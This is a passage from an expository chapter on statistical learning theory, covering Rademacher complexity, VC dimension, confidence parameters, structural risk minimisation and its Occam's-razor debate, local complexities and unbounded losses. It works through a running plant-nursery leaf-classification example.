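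The last rule removes the loss function. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Applying such a function to every prediction multiplies the complexity by at most L, even if the function differs from example to example, as a loss does when the labels differ. The proof, which Krishnamurthy (2017), in *Rademacher Complexity*, gives in a few lines, replaces the functions one example at a time. Averaging over the first sign alone leaves

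½ sup_{f,f′} [φ(f(x₁)) − φ(f′(x₁)) + T(f) + T(f′)],

where φ is the function applied to the first example and T collects the other examples. The difference of the φ values is at most L·|f(x₁) − f′(x₁)|. Exchanging f and f′ doesn't affect the T terms, so we may choose the order in which f(x₁) − f′(x₁) is positive and drop the absolute value. The result is the same expression with φ replaced by multiplication by L.

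The logistic loss, which is standard for training classifiers, has Lipschitz constant L = 1. The squared error has L = 4 if predictions and targets both lie between −1 and 1. The 0–1 loss of a real-valued score has no such constant because it jumps when the score changes sign. The usual substitute is a "ramp" loss, which is 1 when the score has the wrong sign and falls linearly to 0 as the score moves from zero to a distance γ, the margin, on the correct side. Its constant is 1/γ. It is never smaller than the 0–1 loss, so any upper bound on its expected value also bounds the error rate.

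### Linear predictors

These rules leave the complexity of the predictors themselves to be calculated. For linear predictors f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ this takes only a few lines. Suppose the weight vector w has norm (length) at most B and every input has norm at most R. The sum over examples can move inside the inner product:

ℜ̂(F) = (1/n) E_σ[sup_w ⟨w, Σσᵢxᵢ⟩] = (B/n) E_σ‖Σσᵢxᵢ‖.

The second equality holds because the best w points in the same direction as Σσᵢxᵢ and has the full length B. The average of a length is at most the square root of the average squared length, and

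E_σ‖Σσᵢxᵢ‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ E[σᵢσⱼ]⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩ = Σᵢ ‖xᵢ‖² ≤ nR².

The terms with i ≠ j vanish because two independent signs have a product that averages zero. Therefore

ℜ̂(F) ≤ BR/√n.

With B·R = 5 and n = 10,000, the Rademacher complexity is at most 5/100 = 0.05. For the ramp loss with margin γ = 1, the complexity term is at most 0.10 and the slack at δ = 0.05 is 0.012. The error rate is therefore at most the average ramp loss on the sample plus 11.2 percentage points. A margin of 2 would halve the complexity term but usually raise the ramp loss, and one has to choose the margin before seeing the data.

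The bound BR/√n doesn't depend on the number of features, so a head on a million features has the same bound as a head on two if the norms are the same. The inputs may be the outputs of a representation Φ, in which case R limits the length of the feature vectors. Bartlett and Mendelson derive the bound in this form for kernel methods, where there can be infinitely many features. The calculation requires Φ to be fixed, because choosing the best w is not enough to compute the supremum if it also runs over feature maps.

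How tight the bound is depends on the inputs. If they all have length R and are at right angles to each other, ‖Σσᵢxᵢ‖ is R√n for every choice of signs, and the complexity equals the bound, 0.05. If they are all identical, the complexity is about 0.04. The derivation also gives a sharper bound, which replaces R with the root mean square length of the inputs in the sample. With B = 1, if half the inputs have length 1 and the other half length 5, the root mean square length is 3.6 and the bound falls to 0.036.

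Suppose instead that the absolute values of the weights sum to at most W and no feature exceeds X in absolute value. These predictors are the convex hull of 2d functions, each equal to plus or minus W times one of the d features. Taking the convex hull doesn't change the Rademacher complexity, so Massart's lemma for 2d functions gives a bound of XW√(2 ln(2d)/n). With W = X = 1, 10,000 features and 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.045. Limiting only the Euclidean norm of the weights to 1 would give a useless bound of 1, because an input with 10,000 features can have length 100.

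### From a proof device to a measurement

Mathematicians have used random signs to study the largest gap since the early 1980s, but at first mainly as a step in proofs. Koltchinskii (2001), in *Rademacher Penalties and Structural Risk Minimization*, proposed calculating this random-sign quantity from data. He wanted to choose between increasingly rich classes by adding a penalty to each class's lowest training error. The ideal penalty is the expected largest gap, but that depends on the unknown distribution. Earlier penalties replaced it with an upper bound valid for every distribution, and Koltchinskii argued that such a bound often overstates the gap and so requires far too much data.

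His penalty uses one set of coin tosses and equals twice the best match, in absolute value, between the random signs and the losses in the class, plus a term of order 1/√n. He showed that finding the best match is ordinary empirical risk minimisation on a randomly relabelled sample, so the nursery could use its existing training program. He also proved that the method does nearly as well as an oracle who knows the distribution. With high probability, the chosen predictor's expected loss is at most the smallest total for any class, where a class's total is its lowest expected loss, plus five times its expected largest gap, plus terms of order 1/√n.

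Bartlett and Mendelson followed in 2002 with bounds for a wide range of losses and most of the calculation rules above. They applied them to decision trees, neural networks and support vector machines. In their bound for trees, each end node adds at most the share of training examples that it receives and classifies correctly, so many nearly empty end nodes add little. They also showed how precisely one set of coin tosses estimates the expected complexity. For functions between −1 and 1 and a sample of 10,000, the estimate is within 0.027 of the true value with 95% probability, on a scale where the largest possible value is 1.

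Their definition gives values on a different scale because it uses 2/n and an absolute value. The absolute value counts disagreement with the coins as well as agreement, which has the same effect as adding the negative of every function to the class. For thresholds on three leaves, this adds the patterns ++− and +−−. Six of the eight coin patterns then have a perfect match, and the average rises from 2/3 to 5/6. Using 2/n instead of 1/n doubles this to 5/3.

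| Class, on three points | Scaled by 1/n, no absolute value | Scaled by 1/n, absolute value | Bartlett and Mendelson |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Thresholds | 2/3 | 5/6 | 5/3 |
| Every pattern | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The resulting bounds nearly agree. Bartlett and Mendelson bound the error rate by the training error, plus half their complexity, plus √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). Half their complexity is the quantity in the third column, which is never smaller than ℜ(F), so their bound is the three-term bound with a slightly larger middle term. For one classifier and 1,000 photographs, the excess is 0.025. Absolute values also worsen the contraction rule, for which UBC lists an additional factor of 2 and a requirement that the function be zero at zero. However, absolute values are convenient for bounding the gap in both directions at once. Rastogi's slides *Rademacher Complexity* use a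 third convention, 2/n without absolute values, so the definition is worth checking before copying a number into a bound.

### Why this measure

Symmetrisation produces Rademacher complexity without any further assumption about the class, which explains how it got into the bound but not why it should stay there. A better reason is that it can't be much too large. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, give inequalities in both directions for functions between 0 and 1. With absolute values in both the gap and the complexity,

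½ℜ − √(ln 2/(2n)) ≤ E[largest gap] ≤ 2ℜ.

If ℜ = 0.05 and n = 10,000, the expected largest gap is between 1.9 and 10 percentage points. The complexity tends to zero if and only if the largest gap does, so any other measure that guarantees uniform convergence for a given distribution can improve on Rademacher complexity only by constants and terms of order 1/√n. The lower bound applies to the largest gap in the class, but the predictor that training returns can have a much smaller gap.

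Rademacher complexity also depends on the data distribution. The class of all possible classifiers can fit any labels on distinct inputs. But suppose the nursery's pictures come from a catalogue of only 100 different images, all equally common, and n = 10,000. Each image then appears about 100 times, and each copy gets its own coin flip, but a classifier must give all copies the same answer. The best classifier follows the majority of the flips for each image, which gives a complexity of about 0.08. A bound that ignores the distribution would have to allow for 10,000 different images and would be vacuous.

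Rademacher complexity applies directly to real-valued predictions and losses, since its definition only requires multiplying numbers by random signs. The same theorem covers regression, logistic loss and some unsupervised problems.

Adding near-copies of a function to a class barely increases its Rademacher complexity. Suppose the nursery has 1,000 classifiers that give identical answers except on a rare kind of leaf, which makes up 0.1% of the distribution. Even if they could produce every labelling of the rare leaves, their complexity would be at most 0.001. With 1,000 photographs and δ = 0.05, the complexity and slack terms add up to 0.040, compared with 0.039 for a single classifier. The union bound from the first section, which allows a separate chance of failure for each classifier, gives 0.070. With a million such near-copies, the union bound gives 0.092, while the complexity is still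 at most 0.001.

### Where other measures do better

Counting is much simpler, and it gives a tighter bound for a small class whose members have little in common. For M classifiers, the union bound contains √(ln M/(2n)), which is half of what Massart's lemma gives, because symmetrisation introduces a factor of 2. With 1,000 unrelated classifiers and 1,000 photographs, the union bound gives 0.070, while Massart's lemma plus slack gives 0.156.

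The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class is the largest number of points on which the class can produce every pattern of labels. It is 1 for one-directional thresholds and 3 for straight-line heads on two features. A class of VC dimension d produces at most (en/d)ᵈ patterns on n ≥ d points, so by Massart's lemma its Rademacher complexity is at most √(2d ln(en/d)/n). More careful arguments give a bound without the logarithm, a constant times √(d/n).

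For thresholds and 10,000 photographs, the 1971 theorem of Vapnik and Chervonenkis limits the gap between empirical and expected loss to 12 percentage points in either direction, with a failure probability of 0.12%. At the same confidence, the modern proof with Massart's lemma lowers the limit to 6.2 points, and using the exact Rademacher complexity lowers it to 3.5. Roughly two-thirds of the improvement comes from the tighter proof and the rest from measuring the complexity instead of counting patterns.

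Brown University's slides *Rademacher Complexity* state that the Rademacher bound is always at least as good as the one from the VC dimension. Bartlett and Mendelson write, more cautiously, that it can never be much worse. Both statements are about the true complexity, but in practice we often have only an upper bound on it. For a linear head on two features with B·R = 500 and n = 10,000, the norm formula gives a complexity of 5, which is useless unless the margin is very large. The VC dimension gives 0.074 regardless of the norms. With a million features, B·R = 5 and the same n, the norm formula gives 0.05, but the VC bound is vacuous because the VC dimension exceeds the sample size.

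Unlike a data-dependent measure, the VC dimension also determines whether a class is learnable on every distribution, which is true exactly when the dimension is finite. Krishnamurthy gives the matching lower bound. Up to a constant, a method needs at least about (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples to guarantee an error within ε of the best in the class on every distribution. If some classifier in the class makes no mistakes, the number needed is roughly proportional to 1/ε instead, so ten times the precision requires about ten times the data. The three-term bound would require a hundred times as much, because ℜ cannot shrink faster than 1/√n once the losses vary. A localised version of Rademacher complexity, which considers only predictors close to the best one, recovers the faster rate.

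Covering numbers measure how many functions it takes to approximate a whole class. Let N(u) be the smallest number of functions such that every member of F is within a root mean square distance u of one of them on the sample. A theorem that goes back to Richard Dudley turns these numbers into a bound on the complexity:

ℜ̂(F) ≤ 4ε + (12/√n) ∫ √(ln N(u)) du,

where the integral runs from ε to c/2 and c is the largest root mean square value of any function in the class. Sonoda and colleagues also proved this theorem in Lean. The theorem is most helpful for classes where covering is the natural calculation, such as smooth functions or models with a moderate number of adjustable weights, because there may be no neat formula for the supremum. For linear predictors the direct calculation is much better than a simple covering argument. Sutherland compares the two for logistic regression. With B·R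 = 5, 1,000 features, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, his covering bound on the estimation error comes to about 8, and the Rademacher bound is 0.37.

Gaussian complexity replaces the random signs with normally distributed numbers. According to Bartlett and Mendelson, it is at least a constant times the Rademacher complexity and at most a constant times ln n times the Rademacher complexity. For example, a class's outputs on the sample might be allowed to take any values whose absolute sizes add up to 1. Random signs all have size 1, so the largest possible sum of outputs times signs is exactly 1. With normal variables, the largest sum comes from putting all the weight on the draw with the largest absolute size, which is about 4 for n = 10,000. Gaussian complexity therefore tends to give slightly worse bounds, but it has comparison theorems with no equally simple counterpart for signs. Bartlett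 and Mendelson use one to handle predictors with several outputs, which include every learned feature map.

### What it costs

Calculating ℜ̂(F) exactly means finding the best fit to random labels, which is often harder than fitting real ones. For linear predictors with norm at most B, the value of the best fit is (B/n)‖Σσᵢxᵢ‖, which a computer can evaluate immediately. For linear classifiers scored by their number of mistakes, finding the best fit is NP-hard when there are many features, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Bartlett and Mendelson cite this difficulty as the reason for their rules, which bound the complexity of a large class by that of its simpler parts.

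Using an ordinary training program as a shortcut is risky because its errors make the complexity look smaller than it is. Suppose the program reaches an error rate of 45% on coin-toss labels while some classifier in the class would reach 40%. The measured complexity is then 0.10 when the true value is 0.20, and a bound calculated from the lower figure is tighter than the theory justifies.

Rademacher complexity also depends on the whole class, not on the particular predictor that training finds. If the class allows weights of norm up to 10 and the trained head has norm 1, the complexity term is still the one for norm 10. The nursery can partly fix this by setting up classes with norm limits of 1, 2, 4 and so on in advance, giving each a share of δ, and using the smallest class that contains the trained head. This adds only a little to the slack, but two heads in the same class still get the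 same complexity term, even if one came from a search that could never have reached most of the class.

In the second half of his paper, Koltchinskii tried to tie the penalty to the algorithm's search by calculating it over finite pools of functions built up while the algorithm runs, instead of over everything the model could represent. He thought that something similar might explain boosting, a method that combines many weak classifiers and often predicts well even though the class of all such combinations is very rich. The richness of the class is a more severe problem for large neural networks. Many of them can fit coin-toss labels perfectly, so their complexity as a class is close to 1 regardless of which function training finds on real labels.

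## The confidence parameter and the slack term

The slack term, √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), depends only on the sample size n and the confidence parameter δ, the accepted probability that the bound fails. Because δ appears inside a logarithm, requiring very high confidence adds little to the slack.

Suppose the nursery has now collected 10,000 labelled photographs.

| δ | Slack at n = 10,000 | Photographs needed for a slack of 0.01 |
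|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.012 | 14,979 |
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 23,026 |
| One in a million | 0.026 | 69,078 |
| One in a billion | 0.032 | 103,616 |

Going from one failure in 20 to one in a million makes failures 50,000 times rarer but only slightly more than doubles the slack. The last column comes from solving for the sample size, which gives n = ln(1/δ)/(2ε²) for a slack of ε. Reducing the slack takes much more data than raising the confidence. At δ = 0.05, cutting the slack from 0.01 to 0.001 would take about 1.5 million photographs. Hajek and Raginsky build this asymmetry into their idea of an easy learning problem, where the required sample size may grow like a power of 1/ε but only like a power of ln(1/δ).

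The logarithm comes from the exponential in Hoeffding's and McDiarmid's inequalities. Chebyshev's inequality, an older result that uses only the variance, gives a margin of 1/(2√(nδ)) for one fixed predictor. With 10,000 photographs and δ = 0.05, the margin is a tolerable 0.022. With δ = 0.000001, it is 5, which makes the bound useless because the loss cannot exceed 1.

### A full bound in numbers

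Suppose the trained classifier has an empirical loss of 0.08 and the loss class has an expected Rademacher complexity of 0.05. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the three-term bound is

0.08 + 2 × 0.05 + 0.012 = 0.192.

The nursery can state with 95% confidence that the classifier mislabels at most 19.2% of leaves. The complexity term accounts for more than half of that bound. Lowering δ to one in a million would raise the bound to only 20.6%.

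If the empirical complexity is also 0.05, the version of the bound that the nursery can calculate from its sample gives

0.08 + 2 × 0.05 + 3√(ln(2/0.05)/20,000) = 0.08 + 0.10 + 0.041 = 0.221.

*Generalization* (2024), a chapter of lecture notes on the theory of neural networks, gives a bound with the same terms, but on the opposite difference, L̂ − L. Applying that bound to 1 minus the loss gives the bound used here. Using McDiarmid's inequality only once lowers the total slightly, to 0.217.

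### What 95% confidence refers to

Hajek and Raginsky divide all possible samples into good ones, for which the estimate lies within the margin, and bad ones. The parameter δ is an upper limit on the probability of drawing a bad sample. Nobody can tell from a sample which kind it is, because that would require knowing the true loss. If a thousand nurseries each drew their own sample and calculated a bound with δ = 0.05, on average at most 50 of the bounds would be false.

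The 5% refers to the random draw of the sample, so the bound doesn't imply that this particular classifier has at most a 5% chance of being worse than 19.2%. In the earlier example, a nursery buys a finished predictor and checks it on 200 photographs, with a margin of 0.087. Suppose that, unknown to the nursery, every predictor on the market has an expected loss of exactly 20%. If the one it bought makes 20 mistakes, the empirical loss is 10% and the bound is 18.7%, which is certainly false. The theorem still holds, because such a predictor makes few enough mistakes to break the bound (22 or fewer) in only about one sample in 2,000.

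If every predictor on the market had an expected loss of 5%, the same 20 mistakes would give a bound that is certainly true. The probability that a bound is false, given the sample, therefore depends on which predictors were likely to be on the market. A Bayesian analysis would describe this with a prior distribution, but the three-term bound does not assume one.

Some philosophers regard this as a serious limitation. Strevens (2009), in *Remarks on Harman and Kulkarni's "Reliable Reasoning"*, imagines a traveller about to board an aircraft who wants to hear that there is good reason to believe the theory of aerodynamics behind its design. A learning theorist who holds that only methods can be justified can say only that the theory came from a method that will eventually lead to the truth. A bound for a given n is more useful, since it limits how often the method goes wrong at the present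 sample size, but it still describes the method rather than the particular theory.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, mentions two ways to get from a guarantee about the method to a conclusion about the case at hand. The first follows the statistician Ronald Fisher. Either the gap is small or something very improbable has happened, and it is reasonable to dismiss the improbable. The second follows Jerzy Neyman and treats the bound as a policy, under which someone who always acts as if the bound were true will be wrong in at most a fraction δ of cases. In the market where every predictor has a loss of 20%, Fisher's reasoning would mislead the nursery that saw 20 mistakes, while Neyman's policy would work about 1,999 times in 2,000.

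### Dividing δ between several claims

One application of the three-term bound covers every predictor in one class. Additional claims need their own shares of δ, just as the union bound over M predictors gives each predictor δ/M. The shares must sum to at most δ, but they don't have to be equal, and the claims don't have to be independent.

Suppose the nursery tries 20 ready-made feature maps, all trained on other photographs, fits a head on each and keeps the best combination. There are now 20 classes, and each gets a share of 0.05/20 = 0.0025. With 10,000 photographs, the slack rises by about half a percentage point, from 0.0122 to 0.0173. Searching a million feature maps would raise it only to 0.029.

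If the nursery skips this step and uses δ = 0.05 for the winning class, the theory guarantees only that the chance of failure is at most 20 × 5%, or 100%. The real failure rate may be much lower, since each bound is usually conservative. But if the 20 bounds failed independently, each in 5% of samples, at least one would fail in 64% of samples.

The shares of δ have to be fixed before anyone looks at the data. Otherwise the nursery could give nearly all of δ to whichever class came out best, which amounts to not dividing it. The classes must also be fixed in advance, because the proof is invalid if a class is built around the trained predictor.

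Choosing δ after seeing the results does less damage. Suppose the nursery decides, after seeing its results, whether to announce a bound with δ = 5%, 1% or 0.1%. For a given class, the 5% bound is the lowest of the three, so whenever it holds, the other two hold as well. The nursery's announcements therefore fail in at most 5% of samples, but it cannot claim a failure rate of 0.1% for them. If it announces the 0.1% bound mainly when the training loss is unusually low, those announcements may be wrong more than 0.1% of the time, because an unusually low training loss is one sign of a bad sample.

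### Structural risk minimisation

Dividing δ also makes it possible to work with infinitely many classes. Suppose the classes are nested, each containing the one before, and the k-th gets a share of δ/2ᵏ. The shares δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on add up to δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ every predictor f in every class k satisfies

L(f) ≤ L̂(f) + 2ℜₖ + √((ln(1/δ) + k ln 2)/(2n)),

where ℜₖ is the complexity of the k-th loss class. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the slack rises from 0.014 for k = 1 to 0.029 for k = 20. Structural risk minimisation, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced in 1974, chooses the predictor for which the right-hand side is smallest.

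This example uses linear heads with the ramp loss at margin 1, feature vectors of length at most 1, and weight-norm limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8. The complexity term is then at most 0.02 times the norm limit. The training losses are invented.

| Class | Norm limit | Lowest training loss | Complexity term | Slack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.014 | 0.234 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.015 | 0.185 |
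| 3 | 4 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.016 | 0.176 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.017 | 0.227 |

Minimising the training loss alone would select the head with norm limit 8. Structural risk minimisation selects the head with norm limit 4, and the bound of 17.6% holds for it even though the nursery used the same data to choose the class. The slack hardly affects the choice, since it differs by only 0.003 between the first class and the last.

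Halving the share each time is simple, but it makes the slack for late classes larger than necessary. The shares δ/(k(k + 1)) also add up to δ and give the same slack for the first class, but they reduce it from 0.029 to 0.021 for the twentieth and from 0.060 to 0.025 for the hundredth.

Sterkenburg also derives a guarantee for the predictor that the search chooses. If the penalty for each class bounds the gap in both directions, then with high probability this predictor's expected loss is at most the smallest value, over all classes and their predictors, of the expected loss plus twice the penalty. Theorists call this kind of guarantee an oracle bound. Koltchinskii's guarantee for his random-sign penalties is another example.

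### Does this justify a preference for simple classes?

Structural risk minimisation accepts a worse fit in return for a smaller class. This resembles Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler hypotheses, and philosophers have debated whether learning theory gives a reason to follow it.

The philosopher Gilbert Harman and the engineer Sanjeev Kulkarni argue in their book *Reliable Reasoning* (2007) that what justifies an inductive method is its reliability. According to Harman and Kulkarni (2009), in *Precis of "Reliable Reasoning"*, choosing the rule that fits the data best is reliable only within a class of finite VC dimension, and such a class may not contain any good rule. Structural risk minimisation can use an infinite sequence of growing classes by balancing fit against "something else", perhaps a kind of simplicity. As the sample grows, its expected error then approaches that of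 the best possible rule, whatever the distribution. This property is called universal consistency. (Their summary uses ε for the probability of failure and δ for the error, the reverse of the usual notation.)

Consistency is a weak reason to choose a method, however, because it guarantees nothing at any particular sample size. In *Reliable Reasoning*, a review of the book, Kelly and Mayo-Wilson object that the book omits the result Vapnik cared about most, the bound for a given n. Vapnik recommended structural risk minimisation even for classes of finite VC dimension if the sample is too small for a tight bound. Sterkenburg repeats a textbook example of how little consistency requires. A method that memorises the training examples and answers "0" to everything else is consistent whenever the possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

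Sterkenburg therefore bases the argument on the bounds for a given n. The simpler version appears in an earlier paper with the same main title, *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023), where Sterkenburg reasons from ends to means. Anyone who wants a guarantee that training will find nearly the best predictor in a class, on every distribution, has to choose a class of finite VC dimension, and a lower dimension gives a stronger guarantee. At the extreme, this advice leads to a class with a single predictor and nothing to learn, so one also has to use knowledge of the subject to choose a class likely to contain a good predictor.

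The 2026 paper extends the argument to people who still want to use a very rich class. To get the guarantees of structural risk minimisation, they have to divide the class into a sequence of simpler ones and trade some fit for simplicity. To support this, Sterkenburg proves that plain empirical risk minimisation fails on every class of infinite VC dimension. For each large enough sample size n, there are 2n inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Suppose these inputs are equally likely and each label agrees with probability 2/3 with a reference rule, which can be any rule in the class. About 60% of the examples in the sample then have an input that appears only once. A predictor with the lowest training error must match the labels of those examples, including the wrong ones. With probability above 1/45, its expected loss exceeds that of the reference rule by at least 1/48,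 however large n is. Sterkenburg concedes that this doesn't rule out every alternative to structural risk minimisation, and names cross-validation as a possible one.

One difficulty is that the complexity belongs to a class, while Occam's razor is usually about individual hypotheses. A class of only a few rules has low complexity, even if each rule is very complicated. By contrast, the class of sine curves sin(αx) has infinite VC dimension, although it has only one adjustable number, α. Sterkenburg accepts this difficulty and argues only for a preference among classes. Strevens agrees that the VC dimension measures "wiggle room", the freedom to fit whatever data turn up, but doubts that this is the simplicity scientists value in an explanation. Newton's theory of gravity is a standard example of a simple theory, yet astronomers could make it fit awkward orbits by assuming unseen planets,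 as they did correctly with Neptune and wrongly with Vulcan.

The proof also doesn't require simple classes to get the larger shares of δ. One can even split a countable class into single predictors, each with its own share, so that the complexity term disappears and the shares alone determine the penalty. Any predictor can then have the smallest penalty if it gets the largest share before anyone sees the data. The theory gives a reason to fix an order of preference in advance, but it doesn't determine the order.

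This leads to a charge of circularity. The philosopher John Norton holds that a preference for simplicity helps only where the facts happen to match the chosen ordering, so it is really an assumption about the world. Sterkenburg answers that the preference helps a lot if the ordering is good and does little harm if it isn't. His example has 100 nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100 and equal shares of δ. The penalty for the k-th class is proportional to √(k + ln 100 + ln(1/δ)). Without the division into classes, it is proportional to √(100 + ln(1/δ)). At δ = 0.05, the division reduces the penalty by 44% if the best predictor first appears in class 25, and increases it by 2% if the best predictor appears only in class 100. The penalty is smaller with the division whenever the best predictor first appears in one of the first 95 classes.

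This is a good answer, but the small increase in the penalty depends on the shares being equal. If each share were half the previous one, the penalty for class 100 would be 29% higher than without the division. The comparison is also between upper limits on the error, and a method with a lower limit does not necessarily make fewer errors.

Sterkenburg acknowledges that "only 2% worse" doesn't help much if the undivided bound was already useless. He adds that the user can at least tell from the bound what happened: if the method ends up in a late class or with a high training loss, the user can start again with a new design. But if the user designs a new sequence of classes after seeing that result, the guarantee no longer holds on the same sample. The nursery would need either to take new photographs or to have included the later sequence in its original plan and reserved part of δ for it.

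Even a successful argument of this kind concerns prediction rather than truth. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson cite Vapnik's remark that, with few observations, fitting a polynomial of lower degree than the true one is often better, even if the true degree is known. Someone who does this knowingly chooses a false hypothesis because it predicts better.

### Tighter slack when losses vary little

Hoeffding's inequality sets the slack for the most variable losses possible. The 0–1 loss varies most at an error rate of 50%, where its average over 10,000 photographs has a standard deviation of 0.005. At an error rate of 1% the standard deviation is only about 0.001, so the same slack is much larger than necessary.

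Bernstein's inequality takes the variance v of the loss into account. For one fixed predictor and losses in [0, 1], with probability at least 1 − δ,

L ≤ L̂ + √(2v ln(1/δ)/n) + ln(1/δ)/(3n).

The variance is unknown, but it is at most L(1 − L), so one can substitute that and solve for L. The relative-entropy form is tighter still. Define

kl(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

which measures how far apart two error rates are. With probability at least 1 − δ, either L is no greater than L̂ or kl(L̂, L) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n. The upper limit on L is the largest value that satisfies this condition. Hoeffding's bound follows from it, because kl(q, p) is always at least 2(p − q)².

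The table gives the resulting slack in percentage points for one fixed predictor, with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05.

| Empirical loss | Hoeffding | Bernstein | Relative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.22 | 1.23 | 1.22 |
| 8% | 1.22 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 1% | 1.22 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| 0% | 1.22 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

For a predictor with no mistakes, the slack in the last two columns is proportional to 1/n instead of 1/√n.

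The improvement doesn't carry over directly to a whole class. Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson (2004), in *Local Rademacher Complexities*, give a version of Bernstein's inequality for the largest gap. If all losses lie in [a, b] and no predictor's loss has a variance above r, then with probability at least 1 − δ the largest gap is at most

2(1 + α)ℜ + √(2r ln(1/δ)/n) + (b − a)(1/3 + 1/α) ln(1/δ)/n,

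where α can be any positive number. A rich class usually contains some predictors that are wrong about half the time, so r has to be about 1/4. The square root is then the same as the ordinary slack, and the other changes only add to the bound. In the worked example, the best choice of α gives 0.203 instead of 0.192.

### Local Rademacher complexity

Bartlett and colleagues obtain an improvement by applying the inequality only to predictors with a small error, since training tends to pick those.

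The idea is easiest to follow when some predictor in the class makes no mistakes, so that training reaches an empirical loss of zero. The ordinary bound then shows that the trained predictor's expected loss is below some value r, so only predictors with an expected loss below r still matter. This smaller set has lower complexity, and each predictor's loss has a variance below r, because the variance of a 0–1 loss is at most its mean. Applying the inequality to this set gives a smaller upper bound on the trained predictor's loss, which leaves an even smaller set, and the step can be repeated. Earlier work by Koltchinskii and Panchenko used such repeated rounds, and each round needs its own share of δ.

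For a straight-line head on two features, the VC dimension is d = 3. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the complexity of the predictors with a loss below r is about √(rd/n). With n = 10,000 and a starting value of r = 1, the successive limits are 0.0173, 0.0023, 0.0008, 0.0005 and 0.0004. They approach the solution of r = √(rd/n), which is r = d/n = 0.0003. Bartlett and colleagues call this the fixed point and use it directly, without iterating. It shrinks like 1/n, whereas the complexity of the whole class shrinks like 1/√n.

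The constants matter, though. In one version of their main theorem, the fixed point is multiplied by 704, which would turn 0.0003 into 0.21. A second version, which slightly enlarges the set of predictors used to calculate the complexity, gives better results. Still, a faster rate doesn't guarantee a smaller number for a sample of moderate size.

When no predictor is perfect, the analysis has to compare each predictor with the best one in the class, f_H. The faster rate then requires the variance of the difference between their losses to be at most a constant B times the difference between their expected losses. Suppose f_H diagnoses every leaf correctly, but the expert mislabels each photograph with probability 10%. A predictor that disagrees with f_H on a fraction s of the leaves has an expected loss 0.8s higher, and the variance of the difference is at most s, so B = 1.25 is enough. If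 the expert is wrong 49% of the time, the expected loss is only 0.02s higher and B has to be about 50. With coin-toss labels no B works, because predictors can disagree on many leaves and still have the same expected loss.

The faster rate then applies to the estimation error, L(f̂) − L(f_H). It can't apply in general to the difference between expected and empirical loss, since even one fixed predictor with an expected loss of 8% has an empirical loss that fluctuates by about 1/√n. Some local bounds on the expected loss avoid these fluctuations by multiplying the empirical loss by a constant greater than 1. The constant has no effect when the training loss is zero, but otherwise it can cancel the whole benefit of the faster rate.

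Bartlett and colleagues can calculate the fixed point from the sample, which earlier results of this kind did not allow. They prove that this value is within a constant factor of the fixed point for the true distribution. For kernel methods, they calculate it from the eigenvalues of the matrix that compares each training example with every other.

### Losses without an upper limit

All of these bounds require the losses to lie in a known range. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training neural networks, equals −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. It is about 0.1 for p = 0.9 and about 6.9 for p = 0.001, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero.

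A rare kind of leaf can make the basic bound fail. Suppose one leaf in 100,000 is of this kind, and the classifier is so confident in the wrong diagnosis that its loss on each one is a million. These leaves add 10 to the expected loss. But about 90% of samples of 10,000 photographs contain none of them, and on those samples the empirical loss can be close to zero. Increasing the loss on the rare leaves can make the gap between expected and empirical loss arbitrarily large without changing how often a sample misses them, so no slack term that depends only on n and δ can bound the gap.

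One remedy is to keep the model's predicted probabilities away from 0 and 1. If the nursery replaces each predicted probability p by 0.998p + 0.001, no label gets less than 0.001 and the loss cannot exceed 6.9. The slack is then 6.9 times as large as before, or 0.085 for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. This is large relative to a good classifier's loss, since a classifier that always gives the correct label a probability of 90% has a cross-entropy of only 0.105. A lower floor distorts the predictions less but increases the slack, which reaches 0.17 for a floor of one in a million.

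Bernstein's inequality reduces this slack, because it multiplies the range by 1/n rather than 1/√n. If the variance of the loss is at most 0.25 and the floor is 0.001, the slack for a fixed predictor falls from 0.085 to 0.013. However, the nursery has to justify the limit on the variance. Without a floor, it cannot do that from the sample, because the rare leaves that dominate the mean can also dominate the variance. With a floor, it can estimate the variance from its photographs and set aside another share of δ for the chance that the estimate is too low.

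## Representations shared across labelled tasks

The complexity term in the three-term bound counts only the heads if the representation is independent of the sample used to train them. If the same sample is used to train both, the term counts every combination of representation and head. This rule follows from the bound's proof. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, rely on it to bound the loss on a new task using the complexity of the heads alone.

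Suppose the nursery takes 1,000 measurements from each photograph. The representation is a weighted sum of these measurements, and the head is a threshold on that sum. With 10,000 photographs and a fixed representation, Massart's lemma gives a complexity term of 4.3 percentage points. If the nursery also learns the 1,000 weights from the same photographs, the predictor is a linear classifier with VC dimension 1,001, and the lemma gives 81 points. The second term is larger because the procedure searches a much larger class, even though both procedures could end with the same predictor.

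Fine-tuning starts from an existing representation and trains it further on the target sample, so even a small adjustment makes the representation depend on that sample. Tripuraneni and colleagues leave this case to future work.

The nursery therefore needs other data to learn its representation, and labelled photographs from related tasks are one source.

### One representation for many tasks

Suppose the nursery grows T species of plant, and disease looks different on each. Every species is a task with n labelled photographs. Training fits one representation with d features for all the species, and a separate head for each, to minimise the average loss over all nT photographs.

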